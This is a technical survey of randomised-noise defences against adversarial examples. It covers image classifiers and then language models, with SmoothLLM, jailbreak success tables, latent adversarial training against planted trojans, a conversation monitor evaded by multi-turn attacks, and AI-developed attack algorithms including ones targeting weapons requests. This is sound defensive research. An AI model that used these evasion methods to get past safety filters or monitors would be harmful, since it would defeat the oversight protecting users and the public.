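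In these tasks, the attacker's limits give the defender no protection, because overwriting one coordinate takes almost no computation. Training on noise would not help either, because noise strong enough to hide the revealing coordinate would leave an efficient learner with nothing to learn from.

### What follows if robust learning is hard

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that in the cryptographic example, knowing the prime factors lets the classifier recognise an intact string from the generator but not repair a damaged one. The classifier has to try every way of undoing the attacker's changes, so it is efficient only against a small, fixed number of them. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million ways to choose three changed bits and about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten.

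Degwekar and colleagues repaired the example with error-correcting codes. In one version, an efficient robust classifier exists that tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits, but no efficient learner can find any robust classifier that beats guessing. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also constructed tasks in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run in practice.

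They also proved the converse. Suppose that an efficient robust classifier exists for some task but no efficient learner can find one. Attacking examples of both classes then produces two distributions that the robust classifier can tell apart but no efficient learner can. Cryptographers can turn any such pair into a one-way function.

Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying ordinary images gave rise to cryptography. They therefore suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn one probably exists but nobody has found it yet. This is an intuition rather than a proof, since most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist. The theorem also covers only an extreme form of hardness, in which a single efficient attack reduces every efficiently trained classifier to guessing. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produces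 classifiers whose accuracy under attack is well above guessing, though well below their accuracy without attacks, so the theorem does not apply to them.

A task can have both kinds of hardness. Garg and colleagues added their signatures to a task that is hard to learn robustly. In the resulting task, no efficient learner can produce a classifier that withstands attackers with unlimited computing power, but there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers.

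### Counting queries instead of computing time

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gives the attacker unlimited computing power but limits what it knows about the classifier. The attacker knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training examples or any random choices made in training. It can send $q$ queries that each return one of two labels, and must then commit to a plan that specifies a small change for every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ for which the plan almost always causes at least half as many errors as the best attack with full knowledge of the classifier.

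The central lower bound follows from a counting argument. With two possible answers to each query, an attacker can receive at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans. Training could have produced many different classifiers. If no single plan succeeds against more than a share $s$ of them, all the plans together cover at most a share $2^q s$. An attacker who is to succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ therefore needs

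$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of entropy, or how unpredictable the decision boundary is to someone who does not know the training data. More unpredictable boundaries require more queries. Unlike Qin and colleagues' convergence theorems for noisy answers, this bound gives the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. But it grows only logarithmically as the share of classifiers that each plan works against shrinks. A share of one in a million gives a bound of only about 20 queries, and a guarantee of 10,000 queries requires a share of about $2^{-10{,}000}$.

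In one of their examples, the two classes lie on parallel line segments of length $m$, a distance $z$ apart, and the training set has $2m$ random points. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training point. Where one segment has a long gap between training points, the closest one may lie on the other segment, so the classifier makes mistakes near the gap. The positions of the gaps are random, and a query in one place reveals almost nothing about distant places. An attacker who may move points by up to $z/10$ therefore needs a number of queries proportional to $m$ to get close to the best possible attack.

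A linear classifier trained on the same points lacks this protection. Its boundary is a straight line, so an attacker can recover it by locating two points on it with binary search. Finding each point to one part in a thousand takes about ten queries, regardless of the training set's size.

For someone who runs an image classifier, this notion of security is weaker than it may sound. The attacker in the theorem must plan for the whole data distribution, but someone who wants to get one banned picture past a filter only has to explore the decision boundary near that picture. Square Attack needed an average of 137 queries for each image that fooled Qin and colleagues' undefended network.

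Głuch and Urbanke also give a general lower bound on the number of queries, which rises with the classifier's accuracy. It applies if any given point near the data is misclassified by only a small share of the classifiers that training could produce. To reach an adversarial risk of $\eta$ against a classifier with error rate $\delta$, the attacker needs at least $\log_2(\eta/(3C\delta))$ queries, where $C$ measures how far the errors concentrate at particular points. With $\delta=1\%$, $\eta=1$ and $C=1$, this is about five queries.

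Another of their theorems comes closer to defence by noise. It describes a procedure that can wrap any classifier, based on randomised smoothing and random divisions of the input space. The procedure at most doubles the error rate, and the number of queries that an attacker needs is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt d\;\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the classes and $\epsilon$ is the L2 budget. CIFAR-10 images can never be more than $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ apart, so at the usual budget of 0.5 this ratio cannot exceed 2. The theorem does not state the constant of proportionality, but a bound of this form gives no useful protection for such images.

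### Attacks that work on every efficient defender

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, limit the computing power of both sides. They prove that every learning task has at least one of the following:

- a watermark, which marks a model through a hidden backdoor
- an adversarial defence
- a transferable attack, which is an efficient way to generate inputs that fool all efficient defenders and that nobody can distinguish from ordinary data.

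*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) restates the theorem for two classes and notes that a watermark implies a transferable attack. This reduces the possibilities to a defence or a transferable attack, although an attack derived from a watermark has different guarantees.

Adding noise takes little computation, so a defender who adds it is still efficient. No form of noise can therefore stop a transferable attack of this kind where one exists. However, the known example is again a cryptographic construction, which uses a method for computing on encrypted data. The attacker's inputs also do not have to be small changes to a given image, so the result concerns a different threat from attacks limited by a perturbation budget.

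Głuch and colleagues also prove that a defence against all attackers exists for tasks of bounded VC dimension, the measure of a classifier family's richness that Raman and colleagues used. They do not show whether noise could provide this defence, or how much data and computation it would need for a family as rich as modern neural networks.

### Why noise is not a cryptographic key

None of these theorems shows that adding noise to an ordinary neural network makes adversarial examples hard to find. The proofs rely on signatures, pseudorandom generators or an attacker's ignorance of the training data. Gaussian noise with a known distribution provides nothing comparable, because an attacker with a copy of the model can generate as much of it as the defender.

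A standard bound on sampling errors gives the cost of averaging it out. To estimate the probability of the correct class to within 0.01, with 99.9% confidence, an attacker needs about

$$\frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2\times0.01^2}\approx 38{,}000$$

runs of the model. This number does not depend on the size of the image or the strength of the noise. With a signing key, by contrast, each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try, while the defender's own work grows only moderately.

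An attacker who has averaged out the noise still has to search for a harmful change, and that search could in principle be hard. The difficulty would have to come from the shape of the averaged function, and nobody has proved that the search is hard for a trained network. The successful attacks by Athalye and colleagues and by Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that it was feasible for the defences they tested.

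A theory that treats every polynomial amount of work as feasible also leaves out the protection that noise can give. An attack that runs in polynomial time still does so if noise multiplies its work by 38,000, but it becomes impossible for an attacker limited to 10,000 queries. So far, only experiments have addressed whether noise adds that much work to the best attack possible within such a limit.

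## Language models: random changes to prompts and internal activations

A large language model writes text in response to a prompt, and its developers usually train it to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce such material anyway. Defenders have tried randomly changing the prompt each time the model answers, and randomly changing the model's internal activations during training.

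### From pixels to words

Text has no natural measure of a small change. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. The number of altered characters or words is therefore a poor measure of whether two prompts mean the same thing.

Someone attempting a jailbreak can also word a harmful request in any way that works, whereas an image attack has to stay close to an original picture that the model classifies correctly. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer rather than a wrong label, so a person or a program has to judge each answer and can make mistakes.

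A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot change it in small steps along a gradient, as PGD does with pixel values. Automated attacks have to replace whole tokens and test the results, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomised smoothing to prompts. The defence works with any language model and needs no retraining.

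1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and alter a share $q$ of the characters in each copy at random. The defender can replace scattered characters, replace a run of consecutive ones, or insert new ones.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Let a judge program label each response as harmful or harmless, and take the majority verdict. A tie counts as harmless.
4. Return a randomly chosen response that agrees with the verdict.

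The method exploits a weakness of jailbreaks that add a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request. Such strings often stop working when a few characters change. Robey and colleagues call a string $k$-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change, and works otherwise. If the prompt has $m$ characters, the string accounts for $m_S$ of them, and the defence replaces $M$ characters, a copy is harmless with probability

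$$\alpha \approx 1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{m-M}{m_S-i}}{\binom{m}{m_S}}.$$

The sum is the probability that fewer than $k$ of the replaced characters lie in the string. The formula ignores the small chance that a replacement equals the original character. (*SmoothLLM* has $\binom{M}{i}$ instead of $\binom{m_S}{i}$, apparently by mistake.) With $m=240$, $m_S=100$, $M=24$ and $k=6$, $\alpha$ is about 98%. With two copies, the attack succeeds only if both produce a harmful response, so the probability of defeating it is more than 99.9%.

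*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that the assumption rarely holds. On Llama 2, an open model from 2023, the success rate of attacks fell gradually as more characters changed. The fitted curve for scattered replacements drops from about 30% with no changes to 4% with six, and levels off at 1.3%. The paper therefore allows an attack to still work with probability up to $\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the example above gives $\alpha\ge 93\%$, and two copies still stop the attack at least 99.5% of the time.

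That guarantee applies to a string whose own survival probability is at most 5%, but the fitted curve averages over many strings. If one string in twenty survives every change and the others never do, the average is also 5%, and no number of copies will stop the one that survives. We would expect the curve to level off, as it does, if a few such strings exist.

### Results on the models of 2023

Robey and colleagues attacked four models with GCG, which produces strings of odd characters, and PAIR, which produces fluent text. They compared SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters altered, to a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that a language model assigns very low probability. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

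| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

SmoothLLM and the filter, which uses no randomness, both almost eliminated the GCG attacks. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against fluent prompts, but nearly half of those attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. Developers have long since replaced the models tested. Robey and colleagues claimed the state of the art in the June 2024 version of their paper, but only "improved robustness" in the journal version (2025).

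### What the extra copies cost

Using ten copies of a prompt requires ten runs of the model. A graphics processor can handle them side by side, so the time per prompt on Vicuna rose only from 3.7 seconds with two copies to 4.2 seconds with ten. Constructing a single GCG string took about 90 minutes and 256,000 runs, and Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker must do most of the computation. But an attacker can reuse a string, or copy a working jailbreak from a public forum with almost no computation, while the service must run the extra copies for every prompt, including prompts from honest users.

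Altered characters also make answers worse. PIQA is a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers per question, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. With ten copies and 5% of characters replaced at scattered positions, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 62.1%, a loss of more than half its advantage over guessing. Replacing consecutive characters instead lowered accuracy to 67.0%.

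Robey and colleagues also tried a version that answers the unaltered prompt if the vote finds no attack. This version restored the original accuracy on an instruction-following test and gave similar protection. However, the rule printed in their paper cannot have produced these results. It treats a prompt as safe unless every copy yields a harmful response, so it would return the jailbroken answer to most attacks. They may have used the opposite rule, which answers the unaltered prompt only if no copy yields a harmful response.

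### Newer models and fluent prompts

Robey and colleagues adapted an attack to SmoothLLM, but it did no better than the ordinary one. How well randomised prompt defences withstand attackers who adapt to them is still largely unknown, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) uses prompts that were not tuned to any defence.

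The defences did little in this audit, even against attacks that were not adapted to them. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four of the models refused every prompt even with no defence in place. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, on average and for the other two models, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

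| Defence | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 24 | 56 |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2 | 38 | 49 |
| Vote over reworded copies | 16.0 | 32 | 62.5 |
| Vote over copies with masked words filled in again | 10.7 | 36 | 28 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5 | 11 | 52 |

Fluent jailbreaks depend on the meaning of the whole prompt, and a few typing errors don't change that meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced voting over reworded copies of the prompt and reported the best balance between robustness and answer quality among the defences it compared. But a faithful rewording also keeps the meaning that makes a fluent jailbreak work.

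As with images, a vote also reinforces whatever the model does most often. If a prompt gets a harmful response on 70% of altered copies, a vote of ten returns a harmful response about 85% of the time, so voting is less safe on that prompt than a single run.

Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise on Phi-4, from 24% to 38%, to SmoothLLM. Their result with the perplexity filter casts doubt on this, because the filter flagged no prompts and so could not have changed any answer, yet measured success on Phi-4 was 13 points lower with it than without. Differences between runs therefore seem about as large as the supposed effect of SmoothLLM. Only the fall on Granite, from 56% to 28%, is clearly larger than these differences.

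Two recent methods offer guarantees. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs each disrupted prompt, to keep the answers helpful. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies random subsets of a prompt's tokens and takes the majority verdict. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, an attacker has altered five, and each subset keeps ten. About 58% of subsets then contain no altered token, so the majority verdict stays correct if the model misjudges fewer than about 8% of the subsets of the original prompt. The guarantee disappears if the attacker alters 20 tokens, which leaves only about 10% of subsets unaltered, or rewords the whole request, which leaves none.

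### Many wordings, few attempts

A vote makes the verdict on one prompt more predictable, but the attacker can write another prompt. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a 2024 talk by Stephen Casper, points out that a language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so a defence that halves the success rate of each wording only makes the search somewhat longer. At PAIR's 25% success rate against the defended GPT-4, ten independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Similar wordings tend to fail together, which lowers that chance, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it.

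A low success rate per prompt protects a model much better when attempts are limited. If a service blocks an account after five suspicious prompts, and each prompt succeeds independently with a probability of 2%, the attacker succeeds at least once about 10% of the time. At 25% per prompt, that rises to 76%. The limit also has to apply to each person rather than each account, since someone with 20 accounts has 100 attempts. It can't protect a model that people run on their own computers, which, as Pratap and colleagues note, lacks the moderation and abuse detection of hosted services.

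Monitoring can detect patterns across several messages, but only if there is a visible signal. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that reviewed the whole conversation after each turn and added up signs of harmful intent. In four-turn conversations that revealed their harmful aim gradually, 42.1% of attacks succeeded, and the monitor missed 87.9% of those successes. Even against the four models that had refused every single prompt, attacks succeeded in 5% to 76% of conversations. The study did not include a comparison without the monitor, so it does not show how many attacks the monitor prevented.

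### Random and worst-case changes to activations

A defender can also change the model itself. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next, and unlike tokens they can change by tiny amounts. Latent adversarial training uses this to run PGD inside a language model. If $f$ is the part of the network below a chosen layer and $g$ the part above it, the defender minimises

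$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This can be useful even if the attacker has no access to the activations, because changes inside the model may imitate the effects of harmful prompts that the developers have not thought of. Noise training replaces the maximum with an average over random $\delta$.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compared random and worst-case changes of the same length to models' internal activations. They also tested adversarial training on the inputs or, for text, on the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token). They first planted trojans (hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong response) in each model, then trained it further on clean data. They ran each method with several limits on the size of the changes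 to find its best combinations of robustness and ordinary performance.

- On ImageNet photographs, they tested 18 kinds of attack that had played no part in training. All of the best combinations came from worst-case activation changes, and none from random ones. Compared with adversarial training on the inputs, the overall improvement was 68% larger for new attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% larger for trojans triggered by natural features.
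- For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage over adversarial training on embeddings was only 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for trojans. Worst-case activation changes gave the best results where robustness and ordinary performance were balanced, but random changes or embedding attacks sometimes did better elsewhere.
- Llama 2 had to unlearn undesirable text. Worst-case activation changes matched or beat embedding attacks at this. For removing trojans, they won on one dataset and lost on the other.

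The percentages compare the two adversarial methods, and Casper and colleagues give no such figures for random changes. They conclude that worst-case activation changes usually work better than the other two methods. All three methods, including random noise, sometimes made a trojan in Llama 2 harder to remove. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

Random changes are probably weak here for the same geometric reason as with images. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so a random change to one token's activations typically shifts a nearly linear output by about 1/64 of the largest shift possible with a change of that length. Random noise is therefore at a great disadvantage when compared with targeted changes of the same length. Larger random changes might work better, but they would somewhat reduce ordinary performance.

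Training with random noise again requires no search for worst-case activation changes. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 PGD steps to find each such change in a 500-step training run. Both methods add computation only during training, whereas SmoothLLM multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

Random activation noise is still in use. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds it to selected layers and trains the model for only 20 steps to keep its original safe response. It then blends the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's general abilities. Its safety benchmark uses the same kind of random change as the training, so a good score would not show that the model resists an attacker who searches for harmful changes.

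Other recent work focuses on improving the adversarial search. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares attacks on embeddings with attacks on a deeper layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* notes that maximising the loss alone does not use what developers know about particular failures. But according to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), searches with fixed targets produce harmful behaviour too uniform to represent real jailbreaks. Its method drops the targets and searches for activation changes that shift the model's behaviour strongly and in many different ways, and it reports that this wider variety improves safety.

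## How limited practical attackers are, and how that bears on the choice of defence

Noise has mostly worked against attackers who lack gradients, queries or the skill to adapt an attack. Many security practitioners think real attackers are like this, and the evidence so far supports them. But real attackers also tend to ignore the small perturbation budgets that both noise training and adversarial training assume.

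### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) grew out of a 2022 seminar on machine-learning security. The seminar opened with a survey of practitioners, and attendees from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The researchers then searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

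They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate a known website to steal passwords or money. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. A closer look at a small subset of the rest revealed tricks that had been known for decades.

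This sample may leave out the best attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that blocks pages it matches to an imitated brand with high confidence, lets through those with low confidence, and queues the rest for human inspection. If the 9,000 samples came from such a queue, they exclude any attack good enough to get a low score. The incident database has a similar gap because people can report only attacks they notice. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

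A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed such pages to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised others. An attacker may therefore gain more from copying a brand's design well than from finding the best change to each pixel.

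Attackers also face more than one model. In Facebook's spam detection system, which Apruzzese and colleagues also examined, the first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer gets no score to compare after each small change. Adding noise to one model's scores would probably help little, since the attacker never sees them.

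Their third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, which suggests that attackers can use fewer queries if they take more time. Researchers rarely measure that time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

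In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. Outsiders usually cannot query these detectors, and attackers cannot freely change the features of network traffic because they depend on one another. The paper considers changes made without any knowledge of the model the most practical attack, and argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

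But attackers can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. Square Attack shows with images that guessing becomes far more effective when the attacker learns from each result.

### Attackers who ignore the budget

Researchers usually give the attacker a random test image and permit only small changes to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in more than fifty papers on defences. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that people could not distinguish from the original, and could not find a compelling one. They classify attackers by what the attacker's input has to achieve:

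- Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border.
- Someone trying to get past guards and a face-recognition camera can wear any disguise that looks like a real face.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and can design the whole image from scratch.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

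Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking over a stop sign or covering it with a bag is easier than computing a subtle pattern of stickers, the often-cited attack. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The researchers doubt that a classifier is better if it resists tiny changes but recognises fewer ordinary stop signs.

Such changes are far larger than the usual budgets. Covering an 8 by 8 pixel square of a CIFAR-10 image alters 192 numbers. If each changes by 0.5, the whole change has an L2 length of 6.9, about 14 times the usual L2 budget, and the change to each number is about 16 times the per-pixel budget of 8/255. Neither noise training nor adversarial training at the usual budgets prepares a model for changes this large. Even shifting a picture by one pixel, which people barely notice, is a large change in any of these norms.

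Carlini and colleagues' argument for small budgets as a minimum requirement is still somewhat persuasive, but a model that meets this requirement may not withstand the attacks it is likely to face. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard rules apply to deployed systems, where attackers have other methods.

### Tools, copies and cheap queries

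An attacker needs less skill once someone else has written the software. *Auto-ART* cites the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library, and garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses in language models. Developers need such tools to test their own defences, but anyone else can run them too.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also remove most of its protection. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents viewing web-shop pages whose content the attacker controls. With GN-16, apparently a Gaussian-noise defence, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker unaware of the defence and 12.1% against one who knew about it. With JPEG compression, which uses no randomness, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. The informed attacker averaged only two draws of noise at each step. The test used 60 pages, so each figure is uncertain by several points or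 more, but both drops are much larger.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give attackers a surrogate or, if the target itself is open, full access. But surrogates do not always work well. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) tested a filter that catches web pages altered to hide manipulative design from a detector. Attacks computed on three other image networks got past the filter 19.6% of the time, and only 8.4% also misled the detector behind it. This protects well against an attacker who needs one particular page to succeed, but an operator with hundreds of pages could still get dozens through.

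Researchers disagree about how much the need for queries limits attackers in practice. Research papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found these attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in testing. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, argue that tests can also underestimate attacks. Some attacks have notably higher success rates when comparisons account for computing time on the attacker's own machine.

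### Attacks written by AI systems

Adapting an attack to a new defence used to take a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models could do this on their own, using 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 75% of the course implementations but only 13% of the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded against 54% of the course implementations and 21% of the others.

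In the conference version later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the research implementations, while the best combination of agents defeated 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better. Human researchers had already broken over thirty published defences, including some in the benchmark, so the results do not show that AI systems can discover weaknesses that specialists have missed.

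*Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms developed by AI agents succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight language model, while existing algorithms reached at most 50%. The conference abstract by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gives lower figures for the same model, 40% for the AI-developed algorithms and at most 10% for existing ones. The gap was about 30 percentage points in both versions, but the difference between the versions shows how much such success rates depend on the test.

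Jain, Hartmann and Li (*Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026) had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests when only the first round counted, and in 7.9% to 16.8% when they had 15 rounds. Repetition alone could account for much of this rise, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. In six of the scenarios, adding a paragraph about where information comes from to the agents' instructions cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270.

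*AutoDojo* (2026) examined defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed list of attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Automated attacks that needed few resources then succeeded some of the time against four of them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, developers usually test such defences against fixed lists or attacks that use little computing power, so many published results may be too favourable.

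### How many strong attackers justify adversarial training

A defender who can estimate how often strong attackers will appear can calculate which training method causes less harm. Suppose a share $s$ of inputs comes from attackers with full access and a budget of 8/255, and all other inputs are clean. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on clean inputs, $R$ its accuracy under attack, and $c$ the cost of an error on an attacked input relative to one on a clean input. The expected cost per input is

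$$(1-s)(1-A)+c\,s\,(1-R).$$

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured $A=0.9417$ and $R=0$ for uniform-noise training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and $A=0.8383$ and $R=0.4634$ for adversarial training with PGD. Adversarial training costs less when what it saves on attacked inputs exceeds what it loses on clean ones:

$$c\,s\times0.4634>(1-s)\times0.1034,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s>\frac{0.1034}{0.1034+0.4634\,c}.$$

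If every error is equally harmful, the threshold is 18.2%. If an error on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm, as it might when the attacker is stealing money, the threshold falls to 0.22%. The table also covers the case where only one attacker in ten stays within the budget and the rest defeat both models with larger changes.

| Relative cost of an attacked error | Threshold if all attackers stay within the budget | Threshold if one in ten does |
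|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 2.2% |

In this example, noise training is never the best choice. Noise training and ordinary training both have zero accuracy under attack, but ordinary training has a higher clean accuracy, 94.85%, so it does better whenever some inputs are clean. Adversarial training does better than ordinary training once more than 19.2% of inputs are attacked, or more than 0.24% if errors on attacked inputs count 100 times as much as errors on clean ones.

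Noise training is worthwhile only if some inputs are noisy or come from weak attackers, and the equation includes neither. For random noise, we can roughly estimate how many inputs must be noisy from the *PRBench* shares of images classified correctly both with and without noise. If the noise is ±0.12 per pixel value and the other inputs are clean, noise training beats ordinary training once about 3% of inputs are noisy. If the noise is ±0.03, which ordinary training already handles well, about half of the inputs would have to be noisy for noise training to do better.

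Qin and colleagues' results allow a comparison between adversarial training and noise fine-tuning combined with answer-time noise for attackers limited to 10,000 queries. If the reported attack failure rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, multiplying them by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that stay correct. Against the most damaging attack on CIFAR-10, this share is about 35% for the noise defence and 43% for adversarial training. If all errors are equally bad, adversarial training is then preferable once 27% of inputs come from such attackers. On ImageNet, the noise defence has slightly higher accuracy under attack (10.4% against 9.8%) and much higher clean accuracy, so it is preferable whatever share of inputs comes from these attackers. However, both defences still fail on about 90% of attacked ImageNet images, which may make both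 unacceptable.

The equation also assumes that the attacker must use the image they are given. An attacker who can choose among several starting images needs only one that is vulnerable. If each image independently has a 46.34% chance of withstanding the attack, the chance that all five images in a set withstand it is 2.1%. Adversarial training therefore gives much less protection against someone who wants to get any banned picture past a filter than against someone who wants to post one particular picture.

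The share of attackers may depend on the defence. If people learn that a model is easy to fool, more of them may try, so a low share measured today does not justify a weak defence indefinitely. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed for training and the possibility that other layers of the system will stop the attack.

### Designing for likely attackers or for the strongest

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defenders should deal with the most likely threats first, and that real attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. In their view, any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defence should increase the resources an attack needs. They conclude that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are also valuable, because such attackers are more common. They add in the abstract that security practitioners have not given priority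 to defences against adversarial examples.

Gilmer and colleagues give malware classifiers as an example of a useful but imperfect defence. Companies often use them knowing that a determined attacker can fool them, because the classifiers still catch known types of malware from unsophisticated attackers and help analysts sort suspicious files. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that the order in which attackers and defenders act matters. If attackers use a method that does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them, for instance by updating a spam filter after each new campaign.

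Athalye and colleagues, however, argue that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A defender who plans only for today's typical attacker may be relying on an advantage that disappears when one skilled person publishes a tool. If a specialist spends 100 hours breaking a defence, anyone with the resulting program might then repeat the attack in an hour. Drawing fresh noise does not prevent this, because an attack that averages over the noise works on most draws.

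The two positions differ mainly on how long attackers' limits will last and whether the defender can respond in time. Public tools and AI-written attacks reduce the skill an attacker needs, but they do not raise a service's query limit or reveal its weights. Noise that makes an attack exceed the query limit will therefore probably stay useful longer than noise that only disrupts standard attack software. A company that runs its own service can also block accounts and replace the model after an attack. Neither is possible once people have downloaded the weights, and replacing the model comes too late if the first successful attack causes irreversible harm. In those cases, the argument for designing against the strongest attacker is much more convincing, even if no such attacker has appeared yet.
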